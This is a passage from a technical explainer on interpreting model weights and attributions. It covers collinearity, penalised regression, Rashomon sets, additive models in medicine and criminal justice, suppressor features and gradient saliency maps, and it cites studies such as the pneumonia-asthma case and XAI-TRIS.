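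The 95% intervals for both weights include zero, so this reversal of two estimates is only weak evidence that the true weights differ in sign. Houghton and colleagues checked ten analyses against the ratio condition above, and three met it. In two of those, however, the condition doesn't apply because the predictors' correlations with the logit have opposite signs. A positive correlation between the predictors then moves the weaker weight further from zero, so its sign can't reverse. The researchers rightly didn't count those two as reversals, but only after comparing regressions with one and two predictors.

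### Two features that are almost the same

A high VIF signals a different problem, which is that the data hardly determine the individual weights. Suppose two thermometers give standardised readings x₁ and x₂ with a correlation of 0.99, and the target equals x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. The true weights are (1, 0). Predictions made with the weights (2, −1) differ from those made with the true weights by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. The mean squared error therefore rises only from 1 to 1.02, although the weight on x₁ has doubled and the weight on x₂ has gone from 0 to −1.

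Least squares can easily return such a rule. The VIF is 50, so with 100 cases each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.7. In about 8% of samples, x₂ would get a weight below −1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 cases, compared with 100 if the features were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.1 with only 100 cases, so a sample of that size is enough to estimate the thermometers' combined weight precisely, but not how it is divided between them.

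The same reasoning gives the full set of almost equally good rules for any number of features. Let C be the correlation matrix of the standardised features, ŵ the least-squares weights, and d = w − ŵ for some other weights w.

- The error that w makes on a case is the error of ŵ minus d·x.
- The average of the squared error therefore has three parts: the mean squared error of ŵ, the average of (d·x)², and a cross term.
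- The average of (d·x)² is dᵀCd.
- The cross term is zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature.

A rule is therefore at most ε worse than the best one exactly when dᵀCd ≤ ε. This condition describes an ellipse for two features and an ellipsoid for more. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves the corresponding result for ridge regression, where the ellipsoid is centred on the ridge solution. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, so *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) finds an approximate ellipsoid by sampling.

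For the thermometers, with ε = 0.02 and the true rule at the centre, the long axis of the ellipse runs from (2, −1) to (0, 1) and is 14 times as long as the short axis. A single weight can vary by √(ε × VIF) in either direction, which is about 1 here, so the weight on x₁ can be from 0 to 2 and the weight on x₂ from −1 to 1. Their sum stays between 0.86 and 1.14.

Along the long axis, one weight rises as the other falls, so similar features often get weights of opposite sign. Sharma and colleagues show this with two datasets from physics. One describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features, most of which are ten summaries (such as the mean and the range) of each of eight properties of the elements in the material. The other describes 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid by six physical quantities, each averaged over ten distances. The fitted weights varied widely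 between samples and switched between positive and negative across features with almost the same physical meaning. This can happen even when a model predicts new data well, so good predictions don't show that the weights make physical sense.

### What ridge and lasso do with near-duplicates

The usual remedy is a penalty on the weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, and the lasso the sum of their absolute values. The table shows the weights for the two thermometers in three samples that differ by at most 0.02 in the covariance of each feature with the target. Both penalised methods minimise half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the penalty.

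| Covariances with the target | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.99 | (1, 0) | (0.52, 0.43) | (0.95, 0) |
| 1.01 and 0.98 | (2, −1) | (0.61, 0.34) | (0.96, 0) |
| 0.99 and 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0.43, 0.52) | (0, 0.95) |

Ridge gives much more stable weights, but they make both thermometers look about equally important, when the true rule uses only one. Ridge splits the weight because it penalizes the sum of squares, which is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0). The lasso's penalty is 1 for both, so tiny differences in fit determine which thermometer gets the weight. In the first sample the lasso happens to keep the right one, but in the third it drops the only feature in the true rule.

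*A Kernel of Truth* (2020) describes an attempt to tell true rumours from false ones by how they spread on Twitter. The researchers hoped that a sparse linear model would reveal which patterns of spreading mattered, but different random splits of the data produced models of similar accuracy that relied on very different sets of features.

The even split under ridge and the lasso's choice of a single feature come from the penalties, since all these rules fit the data almost equally well. An analyst might prefer ridge because they believe that many related features each have a small effect, or the lasso because they believe that only a few features matter, but they cannot then cite the resulting weights as evidence for that belief. The weights also depend on the strength of the penalty, which analysts usually set to whatever predicts best. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights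 can change considerably while the quality of the predictions hardly changes.

A penalty also makes the predictions depend on the units. If the delivery company switches from metres to kilometres, the weight on distance has to be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect, so the penalty shrinks it far more. Analysts therefore standardise the features before applying a penalty, which again makes the result depend on each feature's spread in the sample.

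Penalties can still be useful for prediction. Lin and colleagues review older research which found that giving every feature the same weight can predict better than estimating the weights when data are scarce. In the thermometer example, using weights of (0.5, 0.5) would add 0.005 to the mean squared error, while least squares with 100 cases adds about 0.02 on average. The equal weights predict better even though they are too far from the true weights for many explanations.

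### What else is in the regression

In the heartbeat example, adding a third sensor reduced the weight on the second to zero. Adding features can also reverse a weight's sign. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes features such as old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

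Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Of 1,000 frail people, 800 are vaccinated, and of 1,000 healthy people, 200 are. Vaccination lowers the risk of flu by five percentage points in both groups:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 25% | 30% |
| Healthy | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 21% | 14% |

A regression on vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +7 points, because most vaccinated people are frail. Adding frailty to the regression changes the weight to −5. Both weights correctly describe the data, but only the second can guide someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, and only if nothing else influences both vaccination and flu.

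In the second regression, frailty has a weight of +20 points, but its total effect is +17 points if nothing else confounds it, because frail people have an overall risk of 26%, compared with 9% for healthy people. The weight leaves out the protection that frail people get from being vaccinated more often (80% against 20%). The weight of −5 for vaccination, in contrast, is the total effect of vaccination. Westreich and Greenland (2013) use the name "the Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading both weights in the same way, after the table where medical papers often print all the coefficients of a regression together. Two coefficients from one regression can measure different kinds of causal effect, even when the model is exactly right and the estimates have no error.

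### Reporting every good model

If many models predict almost equally well, an analyst can report what they have in common instead of interpreting just one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this collection the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by dividing its error after shuffling the feature by its error before, which is a form of permutation importance. A reliance of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. They then report the lowest and highest reliance in the set.

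For the thermometers, reliance on x₁ is 1 for the rule (0, 1), 3 for the true rule and 8.8 for (2, −1). Reporting this range makes clear that a good model may ignore x₁ or depend on it heavily. The method also works for groups of features. Shuffling the two thermometers as a pair multiplies the error by between 2.7 and 3.2 for every rule in the ellipse, so the importance of the pair is fairly certain even though the importance of each thermometer isn't.

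Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect its formula, so they studied models that predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among flexible models whose error was within a set margin of a reference model's, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models within the margin relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, including through related information missing from the dataset.

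That assumption can fail. Ewald and colleagues write that such methods rest on the hope that some of the good models reflect the process that produced the data. In simulations where the true relation was curved but all the candidate models were linear, the ranges usually contained the true reliance when the curvature was moderate, but not when it was strong. Larger samples generally made this worse, because they narrowed the intervals around a wrong answer.

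Later work reports more than a range. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives the distribution of a feature's importance across good models. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) reports only statements on which all good models agree, and leaves two features unranked if the models disagree about which matters more. The researchers tested this on the prices of 1,446 houses, using additive models and allowing about 200 dollars of extra error. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the lack of a garage lowered the best model's predicted price. Other good models disagreed about the sign of this effect, so the researchers left the garage out of the explanation. All the good models agreed that the house's low quality and very small first floor mattered most. The models' predictions for this house still ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars,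 so a small tolerance in average error can permit large disagreements about a single case.

The tolerance is a choice, and Laberge and colleagues note that if it is very generous, there is nothing all the models agree on. Because the tolerance is chosen, the set also isn't a confidence interval. With unlimited data, least squares would recover the thermometers' true rule, (1, 0), exactly, but (2, −1) would still be within 0.02 of the best error. A scientist who wants to know which thermometer drives the target should then trust the least-squares weights, though the set is more useful to an engineer deciding whether one thermometer can replace the other. Rudin and colleagues see a further advantage in large sets, which are more likely to include a model simple enough to understand.

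Reporting the whole set of good models doesn't remove the sign reversal in house prices, though. If the tolerance is 1% of the variance in price, every model in the set gives bedrooms a weight between −0.38 and −0.10. These weights are all negative, so a reader would still need the correlation of 0.3 between bedrooms and price to know that houses with more bedrooms usually cost more.

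## Additive models in medicine and criminal justice

A linear model of house prices has to give every extra bedroom the same effect, whether it is the second or the sixth. A generalised additive model lifts this restriction by replacing each weight with a curve:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here p is the prediction, f_j is the curve for feature j, and g is a fixed function, which for a yes-or-no outcome converts the probability to a logit. If every curve is a straight line, this is ordinary logistic regression. Otherwise the slope of the curve replaces the weight. The slope can change along the curve but depends only on the feature's own value, so one graph per feature still shows the whole model. Analysts usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. Its height at a given value is then the feature's contribution compared with the average.

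A model of this form cannot represent the stairwell lamp, because flipping one switch must change the score by the same amount whatever the position of the other. Analysts can add terms for pairs of features and display them as heat maps, but Liu and Hiabu (2026) note in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that additive models often miss complex interactions.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who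 survived). A less accurate program, which learned if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

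Nobody could read the neural networks, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which also had a negative weight on asthma, but anyone could see that weight and set it to zero or make it positive.

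Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of 10.9%. On test patients, an additive model reached an AUROC of 0.854, and 0.858 with ten pair terms added. Logistic regression reached 0.843 and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.846. The differences are small, but using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data.

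The curves are in log odds. The one for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the average risk is 10%, age alone would put a 50-year-old at 7.8% and an 86-year-old at 13.6%. The asthma term was negative again. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led to the discovery that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because someone had coded every normal or unmeasured rate as zero.

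This is the strongest case for readable weights, and the alternatives discussed so far would not have done better. Asthma had a marginal association with survival, so it is not a suppressor and satisfies the statistical association property. A pattern would also have shown it as protective. The model described the data correctly but was still dangerous, because the hospital needed to know what would happen to asthma patients if it sent them home. Seeing the sign of asthma's weight was enough for a reader who knew some medicine to notice the problem.

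The model could not show why the rule held, because none of its 46 features recorded the treatment patients received. People who knew the hospitals had to explain that the cause was intensive care. The data also could not show how high to set the corrected asthma term, since few asthma patients had gone without intensive treatment.

Inspection also works best when the error is large enough to look absurd. If intensive care had been somewhat less effective, the asthma term might have been slightly positive. A doctor could easily have accepted that value, although it would still have badly understated the danger of sending these patients home.

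Later work looks for traces of treatment in the shape of the curves. Caruana and colleagues found small jumps at 67 and 86 in their age curve. They suggest that retirement may explain the first, and that the second may reflect either different treatment of patients over 85 or an artefact of the model. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* builds additive models from small decision trees, because smoother curves miss such jumps. According to a summary on HealthManagement.org, *hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions*, one test checks whether a jump at a threshold fits better than a locally straight line, and another looks for places where the curve changes direction. The odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with prior chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease.

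A jump at a round number in the curve for age is fairly good evidence of a human decision, since a patient's body hardly changes from one day to the next. But a yes-or-no feature such as asthma has only two values, so its term has no shape to examine and is as ambiguous as a weight in a linear model.

### Curves that belong to suppressors

In the blood pressure example of Haufe and colleagues, suppose that normal blood pressure rises with age along the curve 100 + age²/100, so that it is 109 at age 30 and 149 at age 70. If each point above normal adds 0.05 to the log odds of the disease, the additive model has a rising line for blood pressure and a falling curve for age, −0.0005 × age². The age curve drops by 2 between ages 30 and 70, which divides the odds by about seven, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

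Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, therefore warn that a curve that is not flat does not imply any association between the feature and the target. Their remedy, PatternGAM, extends the linear pattern to curves:

- Fit the additive model and take its curves f_j.
- For each feature, compute a_j = Cov(f_j(x_j), logit) / Var(logit). This is the formula for the linear pattern, with the height of the curve in place of the feature.
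- The curves can have any scale, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. So for each feature, fit a separate logistic regression with f_j(x_j) as its only input. The result, b_j f_j(x_j) + d_j, is the same curve stretched, flattened or turned upside down.
- Measure the feature's importance by how much the new curve varies over the data, for example by its standard deviation.

In the two-feature classifier, the curves are the lines 7.14x₁ and 14.29x₂. The second step gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the third step, b₁ is 0.41, so the new line for x₁ is 2.94x₁, which is the best logit for someone who has only x₁. Because b₂ is zero, the line for x₂ becomes flat. The age curve in the blood pressure example becomes flat for the same reason. If a feature is independent of the outcome, any curve computed from it is also independent of the outcome, so with enough data a logistic regression gives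 that curve a coefficient near zero.

PatternGAM can still miss features that matter, because it can rescale a curve but not reshape it. If the full model has a U-shaped curve for a feature whose own association with the outcome is a straight line, b_j can be zero. If the full model ignores a feature, as with the noisy copy, its curve is flat and stays flat however it is rescaled. An analyst who only wants to know how the outcome varies with one feature would do better to plot that directly.

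Clark and colleagues tested the method on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial image problems whose informative pixels are known by design, and report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of additive models. Their score is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how much importance would have to be moved, and how far, to match the correct answer. They adapted it so that it does not penalise missing an informative pixel. This is consistent with the statistical association property, but it also means that the omissions just described do not affect the score.

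The comparison between the two curves is more useful than either curve alone. Clark and colleagues made it for models that predict death from MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of hospital records, and found features in three roles:

| Role | Curve in the full model | Feature on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | Hardly used | Predicts death |
| Classical suppressor | Used | Does not predict death |
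| Negative suppressor | Used in one direction | Predicts death somewhat, in the opposite direction |

The number of bedrooms in the house price example is a negative suppressor, with a weight of −0.24 and a correlation with price of +0.3. Refitting the −0.24 line by itself gives a coefficient of about −1.3, which reverses its slope. For a feature like this in the hospital data, a doctor who reads only the full model's curve could think that high values go with survival, when patients with high values die more often. The full model's curve is correct for comparing patients who match on every other recorded feature.

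"Indirect cause" is too strong a name for the first role, though, because the noisy copy fits the same description without causing anything. The two curves show how a feature is associated with death, and a causal claim requires outside knowledge.

### A weight on race or sex

Clark and colleagues also applied PatternGAM to COMPAS criminal justice data, to separate information about the target from suppression. As in the hiring example, a model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute may be using the attribute to make predictions or removing its influence from another feature. Someone who confuses the two could wrongly accuse the model of discrimination or wrongly clear it.

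In two invented datasets, the best model of reoffending is the same, but for different reasons. Its logit is 0.5 × prior arrests − 1 × membership of group B, plus a constant. In the first dataset, the groups behave identically, but the police watch group B more closely, so each of its members has two extra arrests. In the second, the police treat the groups alike, and members of B reoffend less often than members of A with the same record.

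| | B watched more closely | B reoffends less |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on membership of B | −1 | −1 |
| Average arrests in A and B | 3 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| Reoffending in B compared with A | Equal | Lower |
| Average logit of B minus that of A | 0 | −1 |
| The same with the membership term removed | +1 | 0 |

The weight is the same in both columns, but the other rows differ. An auditor who has the data can check how often each group reoffends, how the groups' average scores differ, and how removing the membership term changes that difference. A rule against using group membership would create a disparity between groups that behave alike in the first dataset, but would remove such a disparity in the second.

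Real models can use an attribute for correction and exploitation at once, and its weight shows only the sum of the two contributions. For example, contributions of −1.5 for correction and +0.5 for exploitation give a weight of −1, while contributions that cancel give a weight of zero.

The target can also hide a bias. Courts and researchers usually see whether a person is arrested again, not whether they reoffend. Suppose that in the first dataset closer policing also raises group B's log odds of a new arrest by 1. A model trained on new arrests then has a membership weight of −1 + 1 = 0. The model appears to ignore group membership, but it gives members of B a logit one point higher than members of A who behave the same way. None of the auditor's checks would expose this, because members of B really are arrested more often in these data. As with asthma, the association is real but the decision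 based on it may be wrong, and someone has to know how the data came about to recognize the problem.

A third possible reason for a weight on race is that the model fits a straight line where it needs a curve. If a risk score falls steeply with age among people in their twenties and hardly at all later, a straight line for age is too high at some ages and too low at others. If racial groups differ in age, race then gets a weight because it helps correct these errors. Critics of an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, argue that it assumed a straight line for age, and that with a curve the score need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. An additive model avoids this particular mistake because it can fit the curve.

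When a score's formula is secret, researchers can fit two additive models to the same features, one predicting the score and the other the actual outcome, and compare the terms for race. If a group's term is higher in the score model than in the outcome model, the score assigns that group more risk than its outcomes support. Any bias in how the outcomes were recorded carries over into this comparison.

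### More than one set of curves

All of these readings assume that the data determine the curves. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) explains why they may not. Raising one curve by a constant and lowering another by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless, and centring the curves at zero removes it. The serious problem is concurvity, which extends collinearity to curves. If some curve h₁(x₁) approximately equals a sum of curves of the other features, one can add any multiple of h₁ to f₁ and subtract the same multiple of that sum from the other curves, with almost no effect on the predictions.

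Even when features have zero correlation, an additive model can make the same predictions with different curves. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is normally distributed around zero, x₂ is the absolute value of x₁, and the target equals x₂. The model can use x₂ directly and leave the curve for x₁ flat. It can also use a V-shaped curve for x₁ and ignore x₂, or give x₁ a V twice as steep and x₂ a falling line that cancels half of it. All three predict the target perfectly. The variance inflation factor is 1, so the usual check for collinearity would not detect the problem.

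The medical models contain similar overlaps. The pneumonia features include a count of each patient's diseases and separate entries for conditions such as asthma, diabetes and chronic lung disease. If the count were the sum of those entries, the model could make the count's curve steeper and lower every disease term to compensate. The negative term for chronic lung disease might then partly offset the count instead of reflecting better care. This is less of a concern for asthma, because the original rule compared asthma patients with all other patients and didn't depend on a count.

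In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays in total (+0.31) and in the last twelve months (+0.30), six months (+0.28) and three months (+0.21). Each period contains the next, so how the model divides the effect among them means little. Their sum of 1.11, which triples the odds of readmission, is a safer figure to give a doctor.

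More flexible curves make the problem worse because they let the model substitute one feature for another in more ways. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the separate parts of an additive model cannot be identified under concurvity, and concludes that they cannot simply be estimated when one of them is a deep network.

Siems and colleagues reply that training can discourage the overlap. They add a penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between the curves' values across all pairs of features. In the example with the absolute value, the correlation between the two curves fell from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. In another example, the target equalled x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The penalised model usually kept x₁, correctly. When the two features were identical, it kept one or the other, depending on the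 random starting point.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the penalty can make a model more stable, but argue that a single stable model may still misrepresent the data. They generated data in which the target depended directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, while x₅ was x₃² plus a little noise. Models that used neural networks for the curves had a typical error of 0.528 with the three right features, and 0.539 with x₃ in place of x₅. Repeated runs varied by about 0.01, so a researcher could hardly choose between the two models by accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also show that curves with little correlation can still depend on each other nonlinearly, and recommend giving experts several good models to compare.

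The penalty can also do harm when one feature corrects another. In the two-feature classifier, the lines for x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of −0.43 however steep they are, so as long as the curves are straight lines, only dropping a feature removes the correlation. If that feature is x₂, an analyst who plots accuracy against the strength of the penalty would see accuracy fall. In the dataset where the police watch group B more closely, the dropped feature could be group membership, and members of B would again get higher scores than members of A who behave the same way.

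## Image classifiers, whose gradient changes from input to input

In a deep network, unlike in an additive model, the slope for one pixel can depend on every other pixel. The gradient still works as a list of weights, but the list changes from image to image.

In many image classifiers, each layer consists of linear models whose outputs pass through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If an image changes so little that no unit switches on or off, the whole network is exactly a linear model, and the gradient is its weight vector. A change large enough to switch some units also changes the weights of this linear model.

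The suppressor problem also occurs in this setting. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

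When both signals are 1, the gradient is (1, 1, 0), and x₃ looks irrelevant. When s₁ is 1 and s₂ is −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), and x₃ looks like the most important feature, although it records only the disturbance.

The gradient is also accurate only for small changes. Suppose d is zero in the second case, so the score is −1. The gradient predicts that raising x₃ by 1 will raise the score by 2, but the score rises by only 1. Raising x₃ by 2 doesn't change the score. A linear model's weights, by contrast, correctly predict the effect of a change of any size.

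### Equal probabilities, different gradients

An image classifier usually has one logit per class, f_k, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j). A saliency map typically shows the gradient of one logit. Now add the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit:

e^(f_k + g) / Σ_j e^(f_j + g) = e^g e^(f_k) / (e^g Σ_j e^(f_j)) = p_k.

Adding the same function g of the input image to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Because g can be almost anything, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that one can manipulate these gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier.

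This works even for the two-feature rule. If class +1 has the logit x₁ + 2x₂ and class −1 has the logit 0, subtracting 2x₂ from both leaves x₁ and −2x₂. The gradient for class +1 changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0), which happens to match the pattern. Adding 198x₂ to both logits instead would have made it (1, 200).

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image network. It uses Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, to locate a soccer ball. After the alteration, the heatmap computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner, while the one computed from the probabilities was unchanged.

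The simplest remedy is to differentiate a probability or the difference between two logits, because the added function g cancels in both. Nobody adds such a function during ordinary training, but training only rewards correct probabilities, so it doesn't determine the gradients of the individual logits. Yet these gradients often have a clear structure, which is puzzling. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* proposes that the logits implicitly model what images of each class look like. A logit's gradient would then show how to make the image more typical of the class, rather than what the classifier relied on.

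### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) directly tested the assumption behind saliency maps, which is that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction.

Blanking out pixels and watching the accuracy fall is a poor test of this, because the network never encountered such images in training and may fail simply because they look strange. An earlier method, "remove and retrain" (ROAR), avoids this by training a new network on the blanked images. Shah and colleagues extended it to a comparison they call DiffROAR:

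- Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
- Make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, the other only the bottom k%, and all other pixels become zero.
- Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images treated in the same way.
- Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

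A random ranking would score zero on average. A negative score means that pixels with small gradients are more informative than pixels with large ones. Shah and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially robust ones, which learn from images altered slightly to maximize the network's errors.

| Dataset | Standard networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Positive | Positive, and about 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
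| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs) | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

On both photograph datasets, then, the dark areas of the standard networks' saliency maps were a better guide than the bright ones. Gradients of the training loss gave similar results. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so the freedom to shift the logits cannot explain these results.

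DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, though, which may differ from what the original network used. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so the original network could rely on one set while a new network learned equally well from another. The shape of the remaining area may also reveal the class, since it comes from the original network, which has already learned to recognise that class.

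### An image with an uninformative half

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST to have a known right answer. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other block, called the null block, always contains the same kind of square patch with lines through it. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or bottom.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks evidently relied on the digit. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, but the standard networks' gradients also highlighted the null block.

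Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients highlighted the null block because other images had a digit in that position, and they named this effect feature leakage. When they always put the digit at the top in a second dataset, the standard networks' gradients highlighted the digit and not the null block, which supports their explanation.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. An image has d blocks, all containing a little noise. The signal, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, appears in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random. The theorem is about infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer that separate the classes with the largest possible margin, which is the kind of classifier training leads to if it converges. For at least one such classifier, the loss gradient on every image has the same nonzero size on each of the first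 d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest, so it doesn't show which of the first d/2 blocks contains the signal in a particular image.

The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum x₁ + … + x₅ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is always 1 for the first five numbers and 0 for the others. Shah and colleagues trained a linear model, a standard network and a robust network on these data. All three made no errors, but only the robust network's gradient singled out the number with the signal.

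This is probably because the robust network had to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number. Five such changes can shift the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse the sign of a signal of 1. A network that ignores values below 0.35 withstands these changes, because the signal is still at least 0.65. Its gradient is also zero wherever a block is empty. Robust training therefore makes the gradient easier to read by producing a different network, so it doesn't help an engineer explain a standard network already in use.

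Feature leakage is a different problem from suppression. Each of the first five numbers is associated with the class across the dataset, so a method can give importance to all of them and still satisfy the statistical association property. The gradient also describes the model correctly, since a 1 placed in any of the five blocks would raise the sum by 1. But it is a mistake to read the gradient as showing which block determined this decision. Gradient × input does identify that block here, because the other four values are zero, but a null block with lines in it would be less likely to get a zero.

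### A test that bad weights pass

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had introduced a weaker requirement, that a map should change when the model changes. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient backwards, produced nearly the same maps despite these changes. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Shah and colleagues list the plain gradient among the methods that pass.

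*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a method explains a model well. The weights of a linear model change whenever the model does, so the weights (1, 2) of the two-feature classifier pass the weight test, even though the larger weight belongs to the noise feature.

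### Shapes hidden in noise

Later benchmarks were designed to include suppressors. In Clark, Wilming and Haufe's *XAI-TRIS* (2023), the informative pixels form tetrominoes, the four-block shapes of the game Tetris, and the classifier has to distinguish two classes based on a T and an L. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe the four versions:

- In the linear version, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
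- In the multiplicative version, the same shapes multiply the background instead.
- In the third, the shape can be anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR version, both shapes are always present, each either added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether their signs match.

Each version comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and real photographs. Smoothing creates the suppressors because pixels outside the shape then share noise with pixels inside it, and a network can use the outside pixels to remove noise from the inside ones. Popular attribution methods often failed to do significantly better than random scores or edge detectors, which don't use the network.

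The benchmark counts every pixel of a shape as important, although in the XOR version a pixel by itself carries no information about the class, like one switch of the stairwell lamp. Under the strict statistical association property, such a pixel would therefore have no importance.

### Removing the correlations first

A linear model's weights point the same way as its pattern when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. One possible remedy is therefore whitening, which gives the data these properties before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* applied five whitening transformations to small XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise, trained new models, and evaluated 16 attribution methods. With three closely related transformations, explanations were on average almost as good as with independent noise, but the improvement was not consistent across methods.

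In the two-feature problem, these three transformations still leave a nonzero weight on x₂. If C is the covariance matrix and the new features are C^(−1/2)x, the same classifier has the weights C^(1/2)w. The pattern is proportional to Cw, so whitening goes halfway from the original weights w to the pattern. The weight on x₂ was 43% of the weight on x₁ with standardised features, and it is 23% after whitening.

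A fourth transformation, partial regression, replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict. It did less well on the images but gives x₂ a weight of exactly zero in the two-feature problem. That zero is misleading, because the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict is x₁ + 2x₂, which is the whole classifier. The noise feature x₂ is still used, but it is now part of the new version of x₁, so the weights no longer show it.

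### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Many people want explanations to help them catch shortcuts, which are features that predict the class in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. In a well-known 2019 case, layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to a classifier of horses and cars, highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images. The watermark was more common in one class, so the method seemed to have exposed a shortcut.

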